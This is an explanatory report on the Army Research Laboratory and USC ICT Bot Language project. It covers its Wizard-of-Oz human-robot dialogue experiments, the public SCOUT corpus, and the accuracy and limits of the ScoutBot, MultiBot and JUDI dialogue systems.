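# Talking to remote robots: the dialogue research of the USC Institute for Creative Technologies and the Army Research Laboratory

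## The project, the search task and the two hidden operators

Bot Language was a research project on spoken dialogue between people and robots working out of their sight. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) led it from October 2016 to September 2021 with the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) at the University of Southern California. Carnegie Mellon University joined later to help analyze participants' facial and emotional expression. In four experiments, 93 people gave spoken orders to a small wheeled robot exploring a building elsewhere. Hidden experimenters supplied the robot's side of the conversation in the first three experiments, and software trained on those recordings did so in the fourth. The 278 dialogues now form a public collection called SCOUT, the Situated Corpus Of Understanding Transactions.

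The *SCOUT* project page of the USC Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) lists ARL as both collaborator and sponsor. ICT is an Army University Affiliated Research Center, a university institute with a standing research relationship with the Army. The Army wanted a robot that soldiers could talk to much as they talk to each other. Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2023) stress in *Bot Language (Summary Technical Report, Oct 2016–Sep 2021)* that dialogue lets a machine ask about an unclear order and report on its progress. Earlier work on language for robots had mostly dealt with either interpreting people's instructions or producing the robot's replies, not both.

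Conversation also had practical advantages over a joystick. Lukin, Gervits and colleagues (2018) point out in *ScoutBot* that driving a robot by remote control occupies a person who may not be available and needs a better connection than a disaster site is likely to have.

### A method from virtual humans

ICT brought a method for building conversational software that it had developed with animated characters. In its SimSensei Kiosk, a virtual interviewer named Ellie talked with people about signs of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In *A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk*, Morbini, DeVault and colleagues (2014) report two years of development with more than 350 participants. The team studied face-to-face interviews, sessions in which hidden operators controlled Ellie, and sessions with the automated system.

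The sessions with hidden operators were Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which hidden people perform functions that participants believe a machine performs. Researchers call the hidden people wizards, after the man behind the curtain in the story. Designers need to know how people would talk to a capable robot before they can build one, but people cannot show them without one to talk to. Summers-Stay, Cassidy and Voss (2014) describe this circular problem, which the method gets around, in *Joint Navigation in Commander/Robot Teams*.

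It was not obvious that the method would carry over to robots. Ellie needed only a shallow analysis of what people said, because it asked mostly fixed questions in a mostly fixed order and its job was to keep the person talking, whereas a robot that misunderstands an order drives to the wrong place. In *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road*, Bonial, Marge and colleagues (2017) therefore treat it as a critical research question whether the approach works for language about physical surroundings, especially when the speaker is not there.

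*Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges two criticisms of Wizard-of-Oz studies. The first is that they really record people talking to people in disguise, and the second is that a setup built around human wizards may be hard to move onto an autonomous robot. The team's plan to replace the wizards piece by piece with trained software partly answers the second criticism. The first is harder to answer. Participants who think they are addressing a machine may well talk as if to a machine, but a human wizard still understands far more than the eventual software will, and that affects how each conversation continues.

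### SUBTLE and the two pilot studies

Before Bot Language, the Army Research Office had funded a five-year university program called SUBTLE (Situation Understanding Bot through Language and Environment). According to Marge and colleagues' 2023 summary, its researchers produced a working demonstration but deliberately left out automatic speech recognition, which they judged too unreliable at the time and expected others to add once it improved. They also left out dialogue management, which decides how a system responds to what a person has said, because it depended on a module for interpreting commands that they had to build first. Without these parts, they had no practical way to collect spoken dialogues.

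ARL researchers then ran two pilot studies of their own. In *Collaborative Exploration in Human-Robot Teams*, Voss, Cassidy and Summers-Stay (2014) asked colleagues to play either a commander or a "robot navigator", who drove a real robot with a game controller and replied on its behalf. The study involved no deception. The two communicated only by typed chat. The navigator had the robot's video and laser readings, and the commander had a static overhead map.

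References to doors caused trouble almost at once. One navigator typed that there was a door to the right and a door to the left, and the commander replied with an order to scan the next open room on the left. Which door each meant depended on the robot's position and heading, and neither door was visible in the camera image from that moment. The researchers ran the typed commands through SLURP, an existing language-analysis program, which produced an interpretation for only half of them.

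For the second pilot the team switched to speech, having found text alone "painfully slow". Typing had also drawn long, elaborate descriptions from the navigators, which nobody expected a robot to produce. The commander could now ask for a still photo or an updated map. (In their 2023 summary Marge and colleagues describe map and video passing to the commander uninterrupted, but Summers-Stay and colleagues, writing at the time, are explicit that the commander only ever received snapshots on request.)

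The researchers saw signs of a "teeter totter", though they had expected that more shared visual information would simply help. When the navigator could see the photos too, some commanders communicated less, perhaps because they assumed the two of them shared more than they did, and in one such case the navigator got lost. When the navigator could not see the photos, some commanders asked for many more photos. These observations are tentative, because network and hardware trouble cut short 15 of the 29 sessions and the detailed comparison covers only two sessions.

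The more important lesson was that navigators found it very hard to drive and hold a conversation at once. Speech had made the exchange faster, but it now competed with the screen for their attention. They also had to judge when to speak. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Commander-Robot Navigator Dialog* (Cassidy, Voss and Summers-Stay, 2015) gives the example of a navigator who spots a new door and should report it after the pair have finished with the previous door, not while they are still pursuing it. ARL therefore split the navigator's job between two people.

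### What the Commander could see and do

In the main experiments the participant, called the Commander, explored a house-like building through the robot. It had hallways and rooms furnished as, for example, a kitchen, an office and a conference room. Commanders counted doorways, shovels or shoes, and answered questions that took some interpretation, such as whether anyone had occupied the place recently or whether it would make a suitable headquarters. Each Commander first practiced in a separate, alley-like space and then did two main trials of up to 20 minutes, starting from different points in the house.

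The physical robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled vehicle that weighed about 37 pounds and carried a camera and a laser scanner (LIDAR) that measures distances to nearby surfaces. The Commander sat elsewhere with a headset, a push-to-talk button and a screen. The screen showed a floor map that grew as the laser scanned new areas, the latest still photo the Commander had asked for, and a chat window with the robot's text replies. There was no live video, and the Commander could not drive the robot.

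The researchers imposed these limits to imitate a low-bandwidth network, which carries little data and may be unreliable. Marge and colleagues have contested battlefield networks in mind, and Lukin and colleagues mention disaster relief and search and rescue. Continuous video needs a lot of bandwidth, but a simple map, an occasional photo and a line of text can still get through. The limits were simulated, and the wizards could see the robot's live video.

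Before starting, Commanders read a sheet listing the robot's abilities. According to the sheet, the robot would avoid obstacles, recognize some objects, know colors, sizes and spatial terms, and remember where it had been. It could go through open doorways but could not open doors, and it could see only at about knee height. The hidden operators supplied many of the listed abilities. Experimenters gave no sample orders and invited Commanders to speak naturally.

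### One instruction, start to finish

The dialogue wizard listened to the Commander and replied as the robot. The navigation wizard drove the robot with a joystick and never communicated with the Commander. Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2016) explain in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue* that they hoped this design would help them find a good place to divide a future robot's software between conversation and navigation.

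The dialogue wizard did more of this work. This wizard caught garbled or incomplete orders and also checked each order against the map, the photos and the video, which stopped most of the impossible ones before they reached the navigation wizard. The navigation wizard reported problems that the dialogue wizard had missed or that only someone who knew the robot's exact movements would notice.

*SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript of the whole chain. The Commander tells the robot to go through the doorway, turn 180 degrees to the right and take a picture. The dialogue wizard sees more than one doorway around the robot, points this out by text in the chat window and asks whether the Commander means the one on the robot's left. The Commander confirms.

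The dialogue wizard then sends the navigation wizard a short list of instructions in a second chat window that the Commander cannot see. They are to move to "Foyer - Kitchen doorway", turn 180 degrees and send an image. While the navigation wizard drives, the dialogue wizard updates the Commander with "moving" and "turning". The navigation wizard reports when the job is done and the photo has been sent, and the dialogue wizard tells the Commander.

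All this took 81 seconds, according to the transcript's time stamps. Nearly 50 of those seconds passed before the navigation wizard received the first part of the order.

The researchers call each of the two channels a conversational floor, meaning a channel with its own participants. The Commander and the dialogue wizard share one floor and the two wizards share the other, so only the dialogue wizard takes part in both. A transaction unit consists of all the utterances, on either floor, that serve to carry out the Commander's original intention. Here the unit runs from the first order to the final "done, sent".

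The doorway exchange also shows the difference between grounding and symbol grounding. In the study of conversation, grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. The question about the left-hand doorway and the Commander's confirmation are grounding, and so, in a smaller way, are the progress messages. Symbol grounding means linking words to objects and places the robot can sense. The dialogue wizard did this for the robot by matching "the doorway to your left" to a specific doorway that the experimenters had labeled on their own map. Here symbol grounding depended on grounding, because the wizard could not determine which doorway the Commander meant until the Commander answered.

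### Why "move forward" was not enough

The dialogue wizard followed written guidelines that the team had refined in practice runs. The basic rule was that an instruction was executable if it contained a clear action and an endpoint and was possible at the robot's location. The wizard passed executable instructions on and replied to anything else, often by sending the Commander a clarification request, which is a question asked because an instruction is incomplete, ambiguous or impossible.

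The command "Move forward" has no stated endpoint. A person standing beside the robot could watch and call out when it had gone far enough, but the Commander had no live view, and on a poor connection the word "stop" might arrive late. Lukin and colleagues warn in the ScoutBot paper that the robot could then travel too far, which might be dangerous or just confusing. The hidden operators added further delay. In the doorway example, about seven seconds passed between the start of the Commander's last phrase and the first acknowledgment.

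To get an endpoint, the dialogue wizard asked how far to go, or suggested a distance or an object to move to. Instructions usually specify an endpoint in one of these two ways. A metric instruction gives a distance in units, as in "move forward three feet". A landmark instruction refers to the surroundings, as in "go to the doorway on your right", and a person or system then has to match the words to the actual doorway, a step called symbol grounding.

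The number of "how far?" questions in the dialogues reflects this rule, which the researchers chose, as well as the way people naturally give orders. A robot with a permitted default, such as advancing a few feet and sending a photo, would have had less need to ask.

### Five planned phases, four experiments

*Towards Natural Dialogue with Robots* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2016) gave the first outline of the work, with three steps taken from ICT's virtual human research. The researchers would collect dialogues in which a wizard replied freely, give the wizard an interface that automated part of the labor, and then replace the wizard with a system trained on the wizard's decisions. By 2018 the plan had grown to five phases, each ending in an experiment. The added phases moved the work into a simulated copy of the building and finally back to the real one.

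| Phase planned in 2018 | Experiment run | Who or what replied to the Commander | Who drove | Robot and building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Typed wizard replies, real environment | Experiment 1 | Dialogue wizard, typing | Navigation wizard | Physical |
| 2. Structured wizard replies, real environment | Experiment 2 | Dialogue wizard, pressing buttons | Navigation wizard | Physical |
| 3. Structured wizard replies, simulated environment | Experiment 3 | Dialogue wizard, pressing buttons | Navigation wizard | Simulated |
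| 4. Automated interaction, simulated environment | Experiment 4 | Software | Navigation wizard | Simulated |
| 5. Automated interaction, real environment | None | – | – | – |

ARL and ICT did not run the fifth phase, an automated system on a real robot in a real building. The fourth was narrower than planned. In 2018 Lukin and colleagues intended to automate both wizards' roles from that phase on, but in Experiment 4 a person still drove the robot with a joystick. Marge and colleagues explain in the 2023 summary that they wanted to test the dialogue software without interference from navigation errors. A person out of the Commander's sight therefore drove the robot in all four experiments.

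## How the dialogues were collected

In Experiment 1, the dialogue wizard typed every message. Ten people acted as Commanders at ARL's site in Adelphi, Maryland. The researchers wanted to see the full range of things people might say to such a robot, so the wizard had guidelines with suggested wordings but could phrase each message freely.

The wizard's job was demanding. Marge and colleagues explain in their 2023 summary that it involved deciding on a response, writing to both the Commander and the navigation wizard, and avoiding typing errors that might spoil the impression of an autonomous robot. Participants remarked on the slow pace, and often the only feedback they got was "Executing" when the robot set off and "Done" when it finished. A long silence in conversation usually means trouble, and some Commanders who heard nothing assumed that an order had failed and gave a different one.

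Free typing also produced different replies to similar situations. Before software could learn from these replies, the researchers had to identify by hand which ones meant the same thing.

### From typed messages to 404 buttons

For Experiment 2, with ten new Commanders, the team gave the dialogue wizard a screen of buttons that sent ready-made messages. The software came from an ICT project in which people asked a Holocaust survivor questions and the system played pre-recorded video answers. Not all of the robot's messages could be written in advance, because some had to mention particular distances, doorways and objects.

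Bonial and colleagues first sorted the 2,728 messages from Experiment 1 by recipient and by purpose, such as giving feedback or asking about a distance. The wizard had sent 84 distinct messages at least twice each, and these made up 76% of the total. The wizard's guidelines and the narrow task each account for some of this repetition. The team tried to cover every repeated message with a button.

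To handle messages that had occurred only once, some buttons opened a small text slot where the wizard could type an unusual distance or angle into "move forward" or "turn left", but none opened a completely blank message. Typing took time, so common instructions such as "turn left 90 degrees" also had their own buttons. Other buttons used vaguer wording, such as "The one on my left?" in place of a question about a crate on the left. For orders that fitted nothing else, such as "rotate left 200 feet", the wizard had generic replies like "I'm not sure what you are asking me to do".

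The researchers gave every room, hallway, doorway and object in the building its own label and added buttons for them, which more than doubled the number of buttons. The wizard could press "Conference Room Right Chair 1" whether a Commander called it the black chair, the padded chair or the office chair. This made the recordings easier for software to learn from, but only if the software would be used in a building whose contents were known in advance.

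The team tested drafts of the interface by replaying audio from Experiment 1 and then running live practice sessions. One draft button sent the robot to the kitchen door and turned it to face the door. But people often mentioned a doorway only to mark how far the robot should go, and asked it to stop alongside. So the team split most combined instructions into single actions, with separate buttons for moving to a door, moving parallel to it and turning to face it. It also placed the wizard's instructions to the navigation wizard next to the matching updates for the Commander, because the first layout made the wizard keep switching screens.

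The finished interface had 404 buttons on five screens. Two screens held general messages, one mainly for the Commander and one mainly for the navigation wizard, and the other three covered particular areas and the objects in them. When Bonial and colleagues checked the interface against the messages from Experiment 1, 88.7% of the messages had an exact match and only 0.8% had no clear equivalent. Live use was a better test, because they had designed the buttons from those messages.

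### What the buttons changed

The appendix to Bonial and colleagues' paper includes replies to open-ended orders from both experiments:

| Experiment | Commander's order | Reply | Commander's next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, typed | "move forward" | "You can tell me to move to something that you see." | "go forward four feet" |
| 1, typed | "continue to move down the hallway" | "How far should I continue down the hallway?", then a choice between a visible goal and a distance | Go to the end of the hallway, by what looks like a clock |
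| 2, button | "robot go forward" | "I'm not sure where or when to stop moving forward", then an invitation to give a distance or an object | "robot move forward one feet" |
| 2, button | "can you move forward" | The same message, word for word | "can you stop at the second door" |

The first typed reply mentions only objects, although a distance would have worked equally well, and the Commander gave one. The button always offered both options. Each button press also labeled the order before it, so the wizard was in effect sorting the training data while running the experiment.

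The wizard could now also send more feedback. The wizard answered a clear order with "ok" and a paraphrase, such as "I'll move forward three feet". When working out whether an order was possible took time, the wizard sent a quick "Hmm..." to let the Commander know that a reply was coming.

*Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* compares 20 main trials from each of the two experiments. Every trial lasted the full 20 minutes. An instruction counts as successful if it is well formed and the navigation wizard reports having carried it out.

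| Average per 20-minute trial | Experiment 1, typed | Experiment 2, buttons | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances between Commander and dialogue wizard | 128.6 | 190.9 | Yes |
| Words spoken by the Commander | 378.3 | 317.2 | No |
| Transaction units | 34.4 | 46.3 | Yes |
| Transaction units with a successful instruction | 29.2 | 40.3 | Yes |
| Share of units with a successful instruction | 0.83 | 0.87 | No |

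Commanders got more done because the exchange was faster; the share of their orders that succeeded was not clearly larger. The success measure is also generous, since it counts a unit as successful even if the Commander abandoned it partway through.

Most of the extra talk came from the robot's side. Lukin and colleagues report that, with practice sessions included, the wizard's messages to Commanders rose from 1,779 to 3,370, while the Commanders' utterances rose only from 1,819 to 2,161. The buttons also made the robot's language more uniform. The wizard's messages used 311 different words, down from 565, while the Commanders' vocabulary fell only from 738 to 661.

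It is hard to say how much of the gain in speed came from the buttons. The same experimenter played the dialogue wizard in both experiments, and more practice could have made the wizard faster the second time. The team gives this practice as a possible reason why the second set of recordings trained a more accurate classifier. The richer feedback was also introduced with the buttons, and each experiment had a different group of ten people.

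The evidence on coverage is stronger. In Experiment 2 the wizard fell back on a generic reply in only 11 of 926 transaction units (about 1%), spread over 8 of the 20 trials. One Commander had asked the robot to "turn about a foot to your left", which does not translate into an angle. Another asked how far the robot was from the object in front of it, and the wizard could only reply "I'm not sure". Commanders had seen no sample orders that might have steered them toward phrases the buttons could handle. Still, they were all doing the same kind of search in the same building.

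### Experiment 3: a simulated building

The team trained a first classifier on the data from Experiment 2 and concluded that it needed many more dialogues. Collecting them with the physical robot was slow because, for each session, the building had to be free, the robot had to be working, and a robotics expert had to be on hand in case something broke.

Experiment 3 therefore took place in Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator. The researchers built a replica of the house and the practice alley with every object in its original position, and gave the simulated robot the same abilities as the real one. The only difference for the Commander was that the photos were computer-generated.

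The team could now run several sessions a day at three sites, two in Maryland and one in Los Angeles. Over three months, 63 people aged 18 to 70 took part. They produced 188 dialogues, about three times as many as the first two experiments combined.

Earlier research had found that people give instructions in much the same way in real and virtual settings, and the new dialogues were consistent with this. Lukin and colleagues compared 30 randomly chosen dialogues from Experiment 3 with the 30 from Experiment 2. Commanders used almost the same number of different words, 675 in Experiment 3 and 661 in Experiment 2, and asked for 519 photos in Experiment 3 and 565 in Experiment 2. These totals do not show whether people described what they saw in the same way, but they give no sign that the simulation made Commanders more talkative or terse.

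### Were the Commanders really talking to a robot?

The team automated the robot in stages partly to answer the objection that Wizard-of-Oz studies record people talking to other people posing as robots. Bonial, Lukin and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* that they never assumed people talk to robots as they talk to each other, because earlier research had found differences. The buttons did little to answer the objection because they limited what the wizard could say but not what the wizard could understand.

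Experiment 4, in which software replaced the dialogue wizard, roughly shows how much a human's understanding affects the way Commanders talk. Its ten Commanders used 320 different words, compared with 661 to 738 in each of the three sets of 30 dialogues with a human wizard. Lukin and colleagues suspect that people simplified their language, or hesitated to try new phrasings, because of the software's limitations. Its speech recognition had a word error rate of 25%. The Commanders in Experiment 4 were also younger on average, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

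The objection is therefore partly valid. The dialogues from Experiments 1 to 3 are good evidence of how people talk to a robot that understands almost everything, but weaker evidence of how they talk to one that often fails. Automating in stages helped to reveal this limitation but could not remove it, because the software in Experiment 4 was trained on conversations with a human wizard.

### The SCOUT collection

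At first, ARL shared the dialogues privately with research partners at four universities. In 2024 the team released SCOUT to the public under a Creative Commons Zero license, which lets anyone reuse the material without restriction. SCOUT contains 278 dialogues from 93 Commanders, with 89,056 utterances and 5,785 images. There would have been 279 dialogues, but one Commander missed a main trial. About two-thirds of the dialogues came from Experiment 3.

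The utterance count includes everything on both conversational floors. Commanders spoke 25,386, and the rest are messages to them or between the wizards (or, in Experiment 4, between the software and the navigation wizard). The transcripts come as spreadsheets and plain text, with a time stamp for each utterance, and versions with images mark when the robot took each photo. The Experiment 4 files also include the speech recognizer's output, which in one case has "nice picture" instead of "take picture".

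The release includes annotations of how utterances relate to one another and 30 of the laser maps, all from Experiment 1. It omits the audio and the recordings of participants' faces to protect their privacy, so researchers can study what Commanders said but not their tone of voice. Lukin and colleagues caution that the vocabulary may be specific to this search task and that the photos are dim.

ICT's *SCOUT* project page lists only this "initial corpus release", but other researchers have built on it. Matuszek (2025), in *Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models*, describes SCOUT++, an extended dataset that matches more than 11,000 camera frames with spoken commands and robot actions to study how well large language models interpret instructions in disaster response. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) lists SCOUT as one of a few relevant dialogue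 collections, but notes that it was not designed to study the questions people ask robots.

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) compares SCOUT with datasets used to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It found that distinct sentences made up about 39% of the Commanders' speech but less than 2% of the instructions in each training dataset. One of those datasets, RT-1, has more than 3.7 million instructions and a vocabulary of 49 words.

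The percentages make the contrast look larger than it is, because the training datasets attach the same instruction to many recordings of a robot's movements. But SCOUT was also more varied than any of them when Wanna and colleagues compared pairs of instructions for wording, meaning and grammar. Still, its commanders mostly gave short orders and rarely used negatives or conditions such as "if the door is open". Wanna and colleagues recommend interactive collection like SCOUT's to get more varied language, though they did not test whether robots trained on such language perform better.

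## ScoutBot: from spoken command to robot movement

ScoutBot was the project's first system to work without hidden operators. ARL and ICT demonstrated it in 2018 on a simulated Jackal, after training it on dialogues from Experiments 1 and 2. In their 2023 summary, Marge and colleagues call it the first human-robot dialogue system to learn entirely from Wizard-of-Oz recordings.

### The path of one command

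In a sample dialogue that Lukin and colleagues published with the system, the Commander begins with "Move forward". Google's speech recognition service turns the audio into text, which goes to NPCEditor, a program ICT had built for its virtual characters. NPCEditor's classifier searches the wizard's stored replies for the one that best fits the Commander's words, and its dialogue manager decides where to send that reply. Here the best fit is a question, so the dialogue manager shows it in the Commander's chat window and sends nothing to the robot.

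ScoutBot answers "Move forward" with "Please tell me how far to move forward" because one pair in its training data links the two, not because it analyzes the order.

The Commander supplies the distance, and ScoutBot interprets the answer as an order to move forward three feet. The best match is now an instruction like those the dialogue wizard used to send to the navigation wizard. The dialogue manager sends it toward the robot and tells the Commander "Moving..". The team wrote a policy to keep the two conversational floors consistent, so that every order to the robot came with positive feedback to the Commander and no order came with a question.

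The instruction then has to pass from ICT's software to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for robots. Each side has its own message format and its own broker, a program that delivers messages to the components that subscribe to them. A bridge called ros2vhmsg subscribes to both brokers and translates between them. It tags the messages it publishes so that it does not translate them back.

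Finally, a Python script looks up the instruction in a table of fixed strings. Each movement entry contains values for forward motion and rotation, because the simulated robot cannot act directly on feet and degrees. The table covers moves of 1 to 10 feet forward or backward and turns of 45, 90, 180 or 360 degrees. ScoutBot reports when the move is finished. Later in the dialogue, the Commander asks what the robot sees, and ScoutBot treats this as a request for a photo.

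### How the classifier chose a reply

A Commander's order and the right reply may have no words in common. When a Commander said "Take a picture", for example, the wizard sent the navigation wizard the single word "image". The classifier therefore uses a method from cross-language information retrieval, which finds documents in one language that answer a query in another. Gervits, Leuski and colleagues, in *A Classification-Based Approach to Automating Human-Robot Dialogue* (2021), describe three steps:

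1. For every stored instruction and reply, the classifier estimates P(w|W), the probability of each word w in utterance W. Instructions and replies have separate vocabularies.
2. For a new command C, it uses the stored pairs to estimate P(w|C), the probability of each word w in a reply to that command. If past orders like C drew the reply "image", then "image" gets a high probability.
3. It compares P(w|C) with P(w|Rᵢ), the word distribution of each stored reply Rᵢ, and returns every reply whose similarity is above a threshold set during training.

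The dialogue manager uses the highest-scoring reply and breaks ties at random. If no reply passes the threshold, it asks the Commander to repeat or rephrase the order, rotating through several general wordings.

This method needs little data and tolerates hesitations such as "Uh move um 10 feet". But it can only return replies already in its collection, and it treats numbers as ordinary words, so examples of "three feet" and "five feet" do not give it a reply for "four feet". The team therefore added 250 pairs to fill gaps in common instructions, taking 196 from the table behind the wizard's buttons and writing 54 by hand.

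The method also ignores the order of instructions. Bonial and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that "Go to the barrel then take a picture" might match the same two actions in reverse order.

Before training the classifier, Gervits and colleagues used scripts to extract 2,418 instruction-reply pairs from the two experiments and rated each pair by hand for coherence. They kept the 1,663 pairs in which the reply addressed the instruction directly or indirectly. They dropped 146 with a missing or irrelevant reply and 609 in which the reply made sense only with outside context. Dropping those 609 was reasonable for a classifier that uses only words as input, but it removed a quarter of the examples, and Commanders would still give such instructions.

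### Why the accuracy figures differ

The team published three sets of accuracy figures for classifiers built with NPCEditor:

| Source | Test material | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukin and colleagues, ScoutBot paper | A held-out set of unstated size | Not stated | 86% |
| *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* | 85 utterances: one dialogue each from Experiments 1 and 2 | The wizard's choice of button, or an equivalent one | 88–97% |
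| Gervits and colleagues | 183 pairs from three dialogues in Experiment 3 | Exactly the wizard's reply | 61–75% |

The stricter scoring explains only a small part of the gap. The best classifier in the last row missed 45 of the 183 replies, but in eight of those cases it chose a reply that meant the same as the wizard's. Counting those as correct would raise its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

The test material probably matters more. The 85 utterances came from the same two experiments as the training data, which also included other dialogues with the same two Commanders, since each Commander took part in three. The 183 pairs came from people who were not in the training data, and the researchers did not filter out replies that depended on context. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how the classifier would do with a new Commander. They still don't reflect speech recognition errors,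 because the researchers tested the classifier on transcribed speech.

The last two studies also differ on which experiment gave better training data. In *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage*, the classifier trained on button data got 81 of the 85 utterances right and the one trained on typed data got 76. Gervits and colleagues found the opposite, with 65% for typed data and 61% for button data.

The two studies prepared the typed data differently. In the first, the researchers matched each typed reply to a button by hand, which removed the variation in wording. Experiment 2 then had the advantage of more training examples (977 against 595) and, as the team points out, a more experienced wizard. In the second study, Gervits and colleagues kept the replies as text. Their typed set had 247 different replies, compared with 141 in their button set, so they suspect that the button set often lacked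 the reply the test required. When they added the 250 extra pairs to each set, the gap shrank from eight utterances to four, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

### Errors the system did not notice

Gervits and colleagues sorted the 45 mismatches by their likely effect on the robot:

| Type of mismatch | Number | Commander's order | Wizard's reply | Classifier's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
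| Equivalent | 8 | "turn one eighty" | turn 180 | rotate 180 |
| Approximate | 15 | "go west five feet" | face west, move forward 5 feet | face west, move forward 10 feet |
| Dependent on context | 14 | "go to plant" | go to Dark room plant | go to Foyer plant |
| Wrong | 7 | "go back to table" | move back towards table | return to starting point |
| No reply | 1 | "rotate toward camera towards calendar" | move to conference calendar | none |

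They consider the result encouraging because more than half of the mismatches were equivalent or approximate and would still move the dialogue forward. The wrong and context-dependent replies made up only 11% of the test set. But calling a reply "approximate" is generous when it sends the robot twice as far as the Commander asked. If approximate replies also count as errors, the classifier gave a wrong or possibly wrong reply to 36 of the 183 orders, about one in five.

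Only one of the 45 mismatches triggered the request to rephrase. The system could detect a mismatch only by a low similarity score, and a wrong match can still score high because commands such as "move forward 5 feet" and "move forward 10 feet" differ by a single word.

ScoutBot's feedback did little to help the Commander catch such errors. Unlike the wizard's paraphrases in Experiment 2, its "Moving.." message would be the same for five feet and ten, so the Commander would have to notice the mistake on the map afterward.

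More training data helped only a little. In *Comparing Approaches to Language Understanding for Human-Robot Dialogue*, Tur and Traum (2022) repeated the test with 2,058 training utterances, about twice as many as before. NPCEditor's accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, a gain of seven utterances. Only 3 of its 38 remaining mismatches led to a request to rephrase.

They also trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same data. It got 68% right. It made fewer mistakes with numbers but sometimes added details that weren't in the order, turning "go three feet" into "move three feet towards green arrow". It always produced an answer, even when its confidence was low. Tur and Traum argue that no reply is usually better than a wrong one, because the Commander can rephrase an order before the robot acts on it. Sending orders with numbers to GPT-2 and the rest to NPCEditor gained just one more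 correct reply.

ScoutBot's classifier could recognize some landmark instructions, such as "Go to the orange cone", but its movement script could not turn them into movement. The script also had no collision avoidance, which was tolerable in a simulator but would have been a serious problem in a real building. Gervits and colleagues still expected the system to be good enough for the search task, because Commanders gave metric instructions more often than landmark ones.

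### Two robots, then an Army interface

The next prototype, MultiBot, let one person command two robots in a simulated outdoor environment, a wheeled Husky and a small four-rotor aircraft. Marge, Nogar and colleagues (2019) describe it in *A Research Platform for Multi-Robot Dialogue with Humans*. MultiBot kept Google's speech recognition and NPCEditor but replaced the table of fixed movements. Its dialogue manager instead produced a Tactical Behavior Specification, a structured message with an action and any relevant places or objects. Each robot carried out the action in its own way, as a sequence of simpler ones. When ordered to scout, for example, the aircraft would fly and look for injured people. If it found one, it would land nearby to keep watch, or hover if there was nowhere suitable to land.

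At first the user had to get a particular robot's attention before giving it a task. The researchers then linked tasks to robots in the training data, so that "Scout route bravo" went to the aircraft without the user naming it. Because the training examples already specified which robot should do each task, the system did not need to reason about what each robot could do.

In their 2023 summary, Marge and colleagues present MultiBot as evidence that the project's methods generalize. The software carried over to a new task, but the team had to create a new set of instruction-reply pairs for it.

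ScoutBot and MultiBot both sent speech to Google, which did not suit a project meant for places with poor connections. The Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI), which grew out of ScoutBot, uses the open-source Kaldi speech recognizer and works offline. The U.S. Army's *Army research enables conversational AI between Soldiers, robots* (2020) describes JUDI as a way for soldiers to direct robots without looking down at a controller. According to the article, JUDI needed only hundreds of training examples for a task. The Army planned to add it to ARL's Autonomy Stack, a collection of navigation and perception software, and to test it on physical robots in September 2020.

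In the same article, the researcher Matthew Marge describes JUDI as able to draw on the robot's perception as well as the soldier's speech. This was still largely a goal. In 2024 Bonial and colleagues wrote that ScoutBot, MultiBot and JUDI all lacked symbol grounding and a model of the robot's surroundings.

JUDI's progress since 2020 is only partly documented. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies calls it a prototype, with the statistical classifier as its main dialogue component. In March 2023, Marge and colleagues reported that experiments with fielding it were "underway". In the most recent account, from November 2024, Bonial and colleagues describe JUDI handling speech and dialogue for a research system on a Husky robot, with evaluation still in progress.

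### Representing what an order means

The Husky system was meant to overcome the limits of matching words. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph of concepts and their relations. "Turn to the left" and "make a left turn" have the same AMR, so the robot's software does not need a separate example of each. The AMR for "take a photo" leaves out "take", which adds little meaning, and represents the action as photographing.

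Standard AMR does not show whether the speaker is giving a command or asking a question, when an action is supposed to happen, or whether it is already complete, all of which matter in a conversation with a robot. ARL and ICT developed Dialogue-AMR to add this information. Dialogue-AMR also links the speaker's words to actions the robot can perform. For example, Lukin and colleagues show "take a photo" becoming a send-image action with the robot as the one performing it.

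On the Husky, JUDI first finds the closest known intent, then a parser converts the result into standard AMR, and other software matches its parts to objects and movements. Bonial and colleagues report that the robot could carry out instructions with spatial relations and with words that refer to something already mentioned. They had not yet put Dialogue-AMR on the Husky. Marge and colleagues reported in 2023 that both notations could reduce the training data needed for symbol grounding, but the team was still comparing them in 2024.

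The dialogue and perception software still did not work closely together. If the Commander told the robot to go to the barrel on the right but the only barrel was on the left, Bonial and colleagues wanted the robot to notice the mismatch and ask whether the Commander meant the barrel on the left. Their system could not yet do this.

### Interpreting orders with language models

Large language models have since removed much of the need to collect dialogues from the same task before a robot can interpret orders. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a few examples of commands paired with robot code. The model then writes code for new commands, such as going "three meters to the east of the chair", and the robot finds the chair on a map it made beforehand. These commands require no further data collection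 or training. The number in an order becomes a value in the code, whereas ScoutBot needed a stored reply for each distance. ScoutBot also could not go to a chair.

Other systems don't use examples. *OpenNav* (Yuan, Wang and Waslander, 2025) uses a model that handles both images and text to turn a free-form instruction into a series of points for the robot to follow. *NORM-Nav* (2026) divides the work more as ScoutBot does, converting instructions into a set of structured navigation commands and leaving the movement to conventional planning software.

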